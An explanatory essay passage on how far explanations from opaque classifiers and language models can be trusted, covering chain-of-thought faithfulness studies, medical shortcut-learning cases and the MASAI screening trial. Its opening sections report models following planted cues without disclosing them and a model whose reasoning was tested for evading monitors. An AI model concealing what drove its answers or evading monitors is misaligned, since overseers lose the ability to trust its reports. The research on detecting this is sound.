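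A reader can still learn a lot from such a chain of thought. METR had another language model read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and decide whether the first model had used a clue. The second model recognised 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one, so a flag multiplied the odds that a clue was involved by about 26. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

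Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with easy and hard cues. All of them followed easy cues more often than chance, frequently without disclosing it. The rate of undisclosed following exceeded chance by 3 to 38 percentage points. With hard cues, this excess nearly vanished for most models, though one still had an excess of 17 points on a somewhat different kind of cue. The results don't show whether models failed to decipher the hard cues or deciphered and ignored them. Which cues are hard also depends on the model. Most models needed written steps to multiply long numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed them.

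Even if a model needs its chain of thought to solve a problem, that doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that erasing the chain of thought lowered open models' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points, but notes that its proofs don't require the chain to be faithful or readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, based largely on tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring.

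Models can probably do many classification tasks without writing out their reasoning. A model may need written steps to check whether an insurance claim meets six conditions that refer to one another, but it is unlikely to need them to recognise an insult or to connect snow with wolves. The text it writes in those cases therefore need not include the real basis for its answer.

### Predicting the next answer from the explanation

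Another kind of test needs no planted cue. If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict the model's answer to a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this mostly on ordinary classification tasks. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts, once without the explanation and once with it, what the first will decide about another patient who differs in at most two respects.

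The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations add 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested scored between 11% and 37%. The average score was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

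Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

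Bias didn't explain most of the misleading cases, though this example suggests a hidden bias. In the income prediction task, changing a person's sex or race didn't make a misleading explanation more likely. In the breast cancer task, the feature most linked to misleading explanations was whether the patient had received radiation therapy.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants predict a model's answers and made them more confident. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers constructed the new cases.

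Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 30% and 36%, and the substitutes between 28% and 33%. The difference was small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues interpret it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them knew only the case and the answer. Most of the explanations' usefulness therefore seems to come from general knowledge of how such cases are usually decided.

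### How well people know their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reached a similar conclusion about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they picked the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Turpin and colleagues found something similar in language models with the position of the right answer.

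Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced them were often much like the guesses of observers who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people asked for their reasons often apply a shared theory of what would plausibly cause such behaviour, rather than looking inward. When the theory is right, both the person's report and the observer's guess are accurate.

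People also give false accounts of their own reasons, so holding this against models alone would be a double standard. That doesn't make a model's account more reliable, and even a radiologist earns trust mainly through her training and results rather than her explanations.

### Reasons and causes

A person who gives a reason usually does more than name a cause. A vet who says she classed an animal as a wolf because of its legs implies that the legs support that conclusion. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that explanations of opaque models carry no such implication, while Zerilli and Baum et al. hold that they do. On one view, reasons are states of a person, such as beliefs and desires, that lead the person to act. Graff finds it unclear how the states of an opaque model could amount to counting something in favour of a decision. On another view,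 giving a reason shows why a decision seemed good from the decider's perspective, which requires a decider with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff thinks it is more accurate to regard these explanations as causal, and fears that users who take them for reasons will rely on them too much.

Users deciding whether to trust a classifier may only need to know what causes its answers. If removing the snow changes the answer, the shelter has a problem whether or not snow was the model's "reason". Graff is writing about explanation methods, but his warning applies more strongly to language models because they phrase their explanations just as a person would phrase reasons.

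Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that a speaker who gives a reason takes on commitments and must then keep, repair or withdraw them. On that view, GPT-5.2's principle about active measures committed it to going straight on in the second dilemma as well. People break such commitments too, but they often try to keep them, partly because others will hold them to what they have said. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and AI decisions are not equally opaque, because AI lacks reasons that regulate in this way. People can test whether a given model keeps to its stated reasons by changing the case and asking again.

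### An explanation that nobody has tested

Suppose the shelter staff have read the model's explanation, which mentions long legs but not snow, and have no other evidence about how it decides. Before reading it, they thought there was a 30% chance that the model relied on snow. If a model that relied on snow would omit it from its explanation 30% of the time, roughly the average in Young's experiment, and a model that didn't rely on snow would never cite it, the omission lowers the chance to about 11%. If the omission rate were 75%, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's cues, the chance would fall only to 24%. The actual drop may be even smaller, because the cues in both experiments were in the prompt, where the model could refer to them. An association learned in training may never appear in the model's explanation, like the table in the addition of 36 and 59.

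A fluent explanation shouldn't change these numbers much, because language models write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong. If the explanation mentions the snow, the staff have good reason to investigate, though a model can also mention something that made no difference.

People can also treat the model's explanation as an argument and check it. If the model says that a post contains a threat, a moderator can look for the threat in the post. Finding it supports the decision about that post, but it is weak evidence about the next one, because the model may have flagged the post for another reason, just as the landlord turned away a bad tenant out of spite. At the shelter, the long legs are a poor argument, since a husky mix may have them too. To find out whether the snow affected the answer, the staff can delete it from the description and ask again, then do the same with a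 few dozen other descriptions.

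## Classifiers found to rely on the wrong features

The header words occurred naturally in the newsgroup messages, and researchers have found similar flaws in models meant for more serious work, most often in medicine. The cases cited most often are several years old, so they are better evidence of how such flaws arise and how people find them than of how well current models work.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

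*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. On one set of records, a neural network had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 for ranking patients who died above survivors, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

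The project was also testing a program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the training data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Without that treatment, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

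The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network for use on patients. Nobody had shown that the network relied on asthma. Caruana and colleagues write that it had "certainly" learned the pattern, while Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says "probably". The researchers could have checked by changing the asthma entry in some patients' records and running the network again.

That check would not have removed their main worry. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but a network they couldn't read might have learned other dangerous patterns. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight for asthma and change it.

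Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on 4,352 others. The model gives a patient a score for each of 46 features, such as age and temperature, adds scores for ten pairs of features, and converts the total into a probability. Doctors can view each feature's scores as a graph. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

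The hospitals never used the neural network, so nobody knows how accurate it would have been elsewhere. It might well have scored just as high at another hospital that also sent asthma patients to intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, even calls the unrepaired readable model a good one for health insurers. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, so asthma is a wrong feature only for a doctor deciding whether to admit someone, who has to know what would happen without that care.

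### X-rays from two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, as a simulated screening task. One network learned from X-rays taken at Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those sites and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network.

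Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). As a result, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of those without it. Suppose a program ignores the image and labels every Mount Sinai X-ray "pneumonia" and every other X-ray "no pneumonia". For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on X-rays with pneumonia and its accuracy on those without, which here is (0.915 + 1 − 0.201)/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

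A network can use this shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the picture. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right were a strong clue, but most regions of the picture were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

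This showed that the X-rays contained the information, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To find out whether it did, Zech and colleagues put together five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. In every dataset 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the datasets differed only in how many of these cases came from each place. They trained a network on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest and on the Indiana X-rays.

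| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

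The original network's AUC was 0.931 on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Anyone who had split the score by hospital could have seen that much of it came from telling the hospitals apart. The network still did slightly better in Indiana than networks trained at only one of the two hospitals, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756 there. Those differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that a model that relies on a shortcut can still be as good as the available alternatives.

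A network trained and tested only on one hospital's patients may also rely on the wrong features. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Researchers looked through the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the differences between the images to help predict it.

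Researchers have since tried to train classifiers not to rely on such features. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. It did better on another hospital's X-rays than a classifier trained in the standard way, which suggests that the standard classifier had used the direction as a shortcut.

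### Covid-19 and the source of the picture

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Researchers at the University of Washington's computer science school grew suspicious because training data for a new disease were so scarce (Allen School, 2021). The developers had often taken all their X-rays of Covid patients from one source and all the others from another. A network could get a perfect score on such data by recognising the source.

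In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own networks the way the published studies had. They used 408 X-rays of Covid patients, most of them cropped from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 other X-rays from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance (presumably half their advantage over guessing) on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks also lost performance, as did the original ones when the researchers counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of Covid on their X-rays. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team looked for the shortcuts only after seeing the drop.

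They began with heat maps, which sometimes marked the lungs but also left-right labels, arrows, the edges of the picture and the patient's shoulders. They also trained networks to redraw an X-ray to look like one from the other class. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed labels and changed the edges of the picture.

Heat maps tend to mark whatever stands out in a picture, so changing the X-rays directly gives better evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right labels between an X-ray of a Covid patient and one of someone without Covid. The predicted odds of Covid rose by a factor of about a million for the X-ray without Covid and fell by a factor of about 280 for the other. When the researchers instead swapped random patches of the same size, 1,000 in all, only 4 of these swaps raised the odds for the X-ray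 without Covid by more than the label had. Moving the shoulders to the top of one X-ray, where they tended to be in the Covid X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

Networks trained on the Valencia data also performed worse on the other data, even though the Valencia data were supposed to be safer because the X-rays with and without Covid came from the same region. The X-rays without Covid all came from a single hospital, while those with Covid came from several hospitals and from a different period.

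DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For instance, the difference in the patients' position was similar in both datasets, so the networks could have kept using it in Valencia. The team concludes that less than half of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, and that hospitals should require explanations before they use such a model. Vandenburgh starts his argument about knowledge from the same case.

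Few patients, if any, seem to have been at risk. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed Covid with a laboratory test. But at least one of the published networks, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research.

### A tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs long used to compare image classifiers. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.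 Average precision is high if a classifier ranks the pictures with horses above the rest.

The heat maps for the deep network marked the horse and its rider, but some of those for the Fisher vector classifier marked the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the photograph. The team then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. When they edited the tag out of a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

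The tag can't account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to group the heat maps, and the groups suggested that the classifier also responded to horses with riders, and to hurdles and other things found at horse shows. They expect it to fail on horses in other photographs, but they have not measured this.

The deep network also used a shortcut. The researchers had made every picture square by repeating the border pixels to fill the space at the edges. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue sky, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked at heat maps one at a time and noticed it only after SpRAy had grouped them. Changing how they filled the edges strongly affected the network's output. SpRAy did less well on the planted shortcuts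 in Delzer and Bender's experiments.

The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues see this as clear evidence that people can't analyse a model just by observing what it does, but it may only show that few people had tried. Someone who tested the classifier on horse pictures from another collection could have found that it did badly, though they might not have guessed why.

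### Cases with less evidence

Other well-known cases are much less well documented. One is a commercial model from Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis. Hackstadt writes in *Beyond Explainability*, an essay from March 2026, that a 2021 investigation found that the model was less accurate than Epic had claimed, gave many false alarms, and relied on signs that the doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test.

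Investigators can establish that a model is inaccurate and gives too many false alarms by comparing its warnings with what later happened to the patients, but this doesn't show which inputs the model relies on. To find that out, they would have to examine the model, or change an input such as the test order and see whether the warning changed. Hackstadt gives no scores and doesn't explain how anyone established what the model relied on, so the essay is weak support for the claim about doctors' suspicions.

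Delzer and Bender (2026) mention in passing networks that detected cancer in tissue samples from the way a particular laboratory had stained them, or from traces of a particular scanner, instead of from signs of the disease. The X-ray cases make this plausible, but Delzer and Bender give no scores.

### How people found the flaws

In the four well-documented cases, people became suspicious for different reasons.

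| Model | First sign of a problem | Test of the suspected feature | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | A rule that another program had learned from the data | None on the neural network | Not measured |
| Pneumonia X-rays | A lower score at a new site | Varying how common pneumonia was at each hospital | AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 |
| Covid-19 X-rays | The way developers had collected the data | Swapping labels and moving shoulders | Half of the performance lost |
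| Horse photographs | Heat maps | Removing and adding the tag | Expected to fall |

Only the horse classifier came under suspicion because of an explanation method. Both X-ray teams had good reason to distrust their networks before they knew which parts of an image mattered. A hospital in Indiana or Valencia could have decided whether to use one of these networks just by testing it on its own X-rays. The X-ray cases therefore suggest that people can find out that a classifier is bad without knowing which features it uses.

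Testing the asthma model at another hospital probably wouldn't have revealed its flaw. A test at a new site exposes a shortcut that stops working there, as hospital labels do, but not one that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give another example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network could learn to look for the tube. It might do well on X-rays from any hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need it most. If the claim about the sepsis model is true, that model has a similar flaw, since doctors everywhere order tests when they suspect sepsis.

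Someone who suspects that the network relies on chest tubes can test it on X-rays taken before treatment. The equivalent test for asthma would require sending asthma patients home without the care they need, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. The safest way to discover the problem is for a doctor to see that the model treats asthma as a good sign and recognise the danger. The asthma case supports the conditional reading of the thesis, because no other evidence covers the model's intended use.

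The doctor may not need to see inside the opaque model. In the 1990s, the researchers learned about asthma from a different program trained on the same kind of data, and the Covid team's first suspicion came from the data alone. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a method for checking a dataset, using networks trained to detect one specific difference between its Covid and non-Covid X-rays, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. The networks detected differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but no such shortcuts in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. A developer could use this method before training a classifier, but it finds only the shortcuts that somebody has thought to look for.

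### The limits of case reports

Case reports show that some classifiers rely on the wrong features, but not how common this is. Researchers have more reason to publish a striking failure than an audit that found nothing wrong, and nobody keeps a count of the models that use sound features. The earlier example used an invented figure of 30% for the share of classifiers that relied on a shortcut, and these cases can't be used to estimate the real share.

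A study is more informative if it also reports the comparisons in which nothing went wrong. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between hospitals where a network was trained and hospitals that were new to it. In three of them, the network did significantly worse at the new hospital. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than where they were trained, but with only 39 cases of pneumonia in the Indiana data, the study could have missed a real drop.

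Accuracy can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with shortcuts. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a network for detecting Covid had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays but 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so the virus, the patients or their treatment might have changed. In Zech and colleagues' study, all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, and people labelled them by hand, whereas software labelled the X-rays from the other two places. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't prove by itself that the network relied on the hospital. The experiment with five datasets is much stronger evidence, because the Indiana X-rays were the same each time.

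A feature that clearly affects a model's answers may not be the cause of its errors. Vandenburgh notes that it is usually unclear how the features an explanation highlights contribute to a decision. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the labels on one pair of X-rays and established that the labels strongly influenced the network's answers for that pair. Finding out how many of the network's errors in Valencia were due to labels would require removing the labels from all the Valencia X-rays and counting how many wrong answers became right.

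## Trials and approval of classifiers whose features are unknown

Randomised trials provide the best evidence that a classifier can be trusted on its results alone. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the classifier, then compare the two groups' outcomes. The main example is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of X-ray screening for breast cancer.

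In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. The MASAI researchers used a program called Transpara to decide whose X-rays needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's software randomly assigned 105,934 women to either a control group, whose X-rays were all read by two radiologists, or a group in which Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that 7.2% of these examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten had one reader instead of two.

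Transpara uses deep learning. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. They also write that it looks for calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions, but they don't say which features of a deposit or lesion raise the score.

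### What the radiologists saw

The radiologists saw the overall score of every examination the program had analysed, in their list of cases and beside the X-ray. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, they could also see marks around suspicious areas, each with its own number on a scale up to 98. These marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists had instructions to read the X-ray without them and turn them on at the end. In one case, the program circled a small mass and gave it 84, and the woman turned out to have an invasive cancer 5 mm across.

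A mark of this kind is a partial explanation. Like a heat map, it shows where the program found something but not what it found. A radiologist doesn't have to take the mark on trust, because she can look at the area and judge it herself. Examinations with scores from 1 to 7, about three quarters of those in the first 80,000 women, had no marks. The radiologist had only the score, and the hospital had dropped the second reader because of it. This part of the procedure came close to trust without explanation, although a radiologist still looked at every X-ray.

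The radiologists also used their own judgment. The program flagged about 1% of the women as at extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of them. But Lång and colleagues did want the scores to make the radiologists more suspicious of high-scoring X-rays and less suspicious of low-scoring ones.

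The trial had no group in which radiologists saw the scores but not the marks, so its results don't show how much the marks contributed.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

| | With Transpara | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
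| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of cancers found was 29% higher with the program (95% interval 9% to 51%), and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have harmed the woman. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three of the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which are the least likely to matter.

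The number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, is a better check on the missing second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the interval cancer rates in the table, which correspond to about 82 cancers with the program and 93 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an increase of 18%, is just inside that limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the program did not cause many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that the program prevented any. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), say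 the study was too small to show superiority on this measure. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Radiologists using the program found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the program and perhaps came to trust it more, because they saw the results of further tests on the women they called back. If so, their trust came from the program's track record. But the difference between the two figures could also be due to chance, and nobody measured the radiologists' trust.

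### The classifier together with its users

Held-out accuracy measures how often a classifier's answers are right, but patients benefit only if someone acts differently because of those answers. A trial measures whether that happens. A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of doctors who use it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. The model alone scored 92%, but doctors who could use it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by those who couldn't.

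LungIMPACT, a trial in five English hospital trusts, had a similar result with patients. It used qXR, a program that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, the program had been highly accurate in earlier tests. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026). On randomly chosen days, the program moved X-rays that looked abnormal to the front of the queue. Radiologists could see its marks on the images every day, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering the queue.

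Radiologists reported the X-rays after a median of 34 hours on days with priority and 47 hours on days without. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way, and the time to a diagnosis of lung cancer was 44 days with priority and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff read the X-ray at once and sent patients for a scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The wait for scans was probably the obstacle in LungIMPACT, and knowing which features qXR used would not have shortened it.

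The trial also shows that early results may not hold. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported an interim analysis in which patients with priority waited 27 days for a scan and those without it waited 32. The difference was significant, but it had disappeared by the end of the trial.

A trial in Taiwan went further than either of these and measured deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports on 15,965 hospital patients and a program that predicted from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, who was at high risk of dying. The doctors of a random half of the patients received the program's report, with a warning if the risk was high. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, gives the results. Within 90 days, 3.6%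 of the patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the program rated as high risk, whose death rate was about 31% lower with alerts (95% interval 10% to 47%).

This is unusually strong evidence for an opaque program, since Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* found that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had aimed mainly to reduce deaths. But it is still one trial, and another review, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, notes that several of its authors benefit financially from the system. It was also unclear how the alerts saved lives, as ConsultantLive's *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality* reported, though it was once unclear how aspirin worked too.

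A trial can also expose a flaw like the asthma rule, because people act on the predictions. But patients could be harmed before researchers discover the flaw, so the researchers need a rule for stopping early. In MASAI, they could have stopped after 80,000 women if 3 or fewer cancers were found per 1,000 women in the program's group.

A trial can still miss harm to a small group, because its main result is an average. In MASAI, radiologists using Transpara found more cancers overall but fewer lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on an X-ray (31 with the program, 40 without). The difference could be due to chance, so MASAI alone can't show whether the program makes radiologists miss more of these cancers. Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no sign that the program scores them too low. Someone who knew that the program relied on features that lobular cancers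 often lack would have a reason to investigate further.

### New machines, new patients and new versions

All the women in MASAI were X-rayed on one manufacturer's machines. The radiologists all worked at one unit in Malmö. Most were experienced, and they called back few women by international standards. Hernström and colleagues name the single type of machine and the Swedish setting as limits on how far the results apply. They did not record ethnicity, so they can't compare the program's performance between ethnic groups.

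The program's makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but in this setting only 7.2% got a 10. In a new place, the same program with the same settings can therefore send a different share of women's examinations to be read by two radiologists, though this isn't evidence that the program was wrong.

Software also changes after it is tested. MASAI tested version 1.7, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared with version 2.1 on earlier examinations. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one. For interval cancers, the shares were nearly equal (44.5% and 45.0%). On this evidence, the update is an improvement, but mainly for cancers that radiologists were already finding. Nobody has shown that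 radiologists using version 2.1 would get the same results as those using version 1.7.

Lång and colleagues plan to keep the MASAI X-rays so that researchers can run new versions of the classifier on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This is much cheaper than a new trial and would show if an update had made the classifier worse at spotting cancers, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to different scores and marks. The LungIMPACT researchers avoided the problem of updates by allowing none until the trial was over, but a hospital can't refuse updates for ever.

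### Monitoring after deployment

Lång and colleagues consider it more important that hospitals monitor the program while they use it. Each week, a hospital can count how many examinations get each score, before it knows who has cancer. A sudden change may point to a new machine or a faulty update. Within a few months, the hospital can see how many of the women it called back had cancer. Hospitals that don't check may rely on a poor program for a long time. Sánchez mentions a sepsis model that was already in use when outside researchers tested it and found an AUC of only 0.63.

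The most important outcomes, such as interval cancers, are the slowest to appear. Interval cancers can take up to two years, and they are rare. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and expects 15 or 16 interval cancers. If an update to the program raised the rate by half, the clinic would expect about 23. But chance alone would produce 23 or more in about 4% of ordinary years, and after a real increase the clinic would still see fewer than 23 about half the time. One clinic might need several years to be sure, so clinics that use the same version have good reason to pool their figures.

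Monitoring can also mislead when the program changes how doctors treat patients. If warnings from the Taiwanese program lead to better care, fewer of the flagged patients will die, and the program will seem to have exaggerated their risk. A developer who retrained it on these records might teach it that dangerous signs are harmless, as in the asthma case. A trial avoids this problem because it has a control group. A hospital could keep a small control group by withholding the warnings for a few randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to defend once the warnings seem to save lives.

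### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most diagnostic software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on it. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, suggests ways to meet this condition, such as describing the software's logic and data in plain language. Another condition is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. Programs that read mammograms, chest X-rays or electrocardiograms therefore can't use the exemption, even if doctors can review the basis for the programs' recommendations.

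The makers of these programs have to show the FDA that the programs are safe and effective, usually by showing that a program performs about as well as a similar one already on the market. Tests on stored images can be enough, so FDA clearance is often much weaker evidence than a trial like MASAI. A maker can also ask the FDA to approve a plan that lists intended changes to a program and the tests that each must pass. It can then release those changes without a new application.

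The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must make these systems suitably accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and must monitor them after sale. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties until December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws. In the 2024 Act, those products included medical devices.

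Article 86 of the Act applies to decisions that seriously affect a person and rest on a system from the list, which includes hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and emergency triage of patients. It gives the person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Being a medical device is not enough to bring a program that helps radiologists read screening X-rays under the article. A bank that refuses a loan because of an opaque score probably could not state the main elements of that decision without knowing which facts about the applicant lowered the score.

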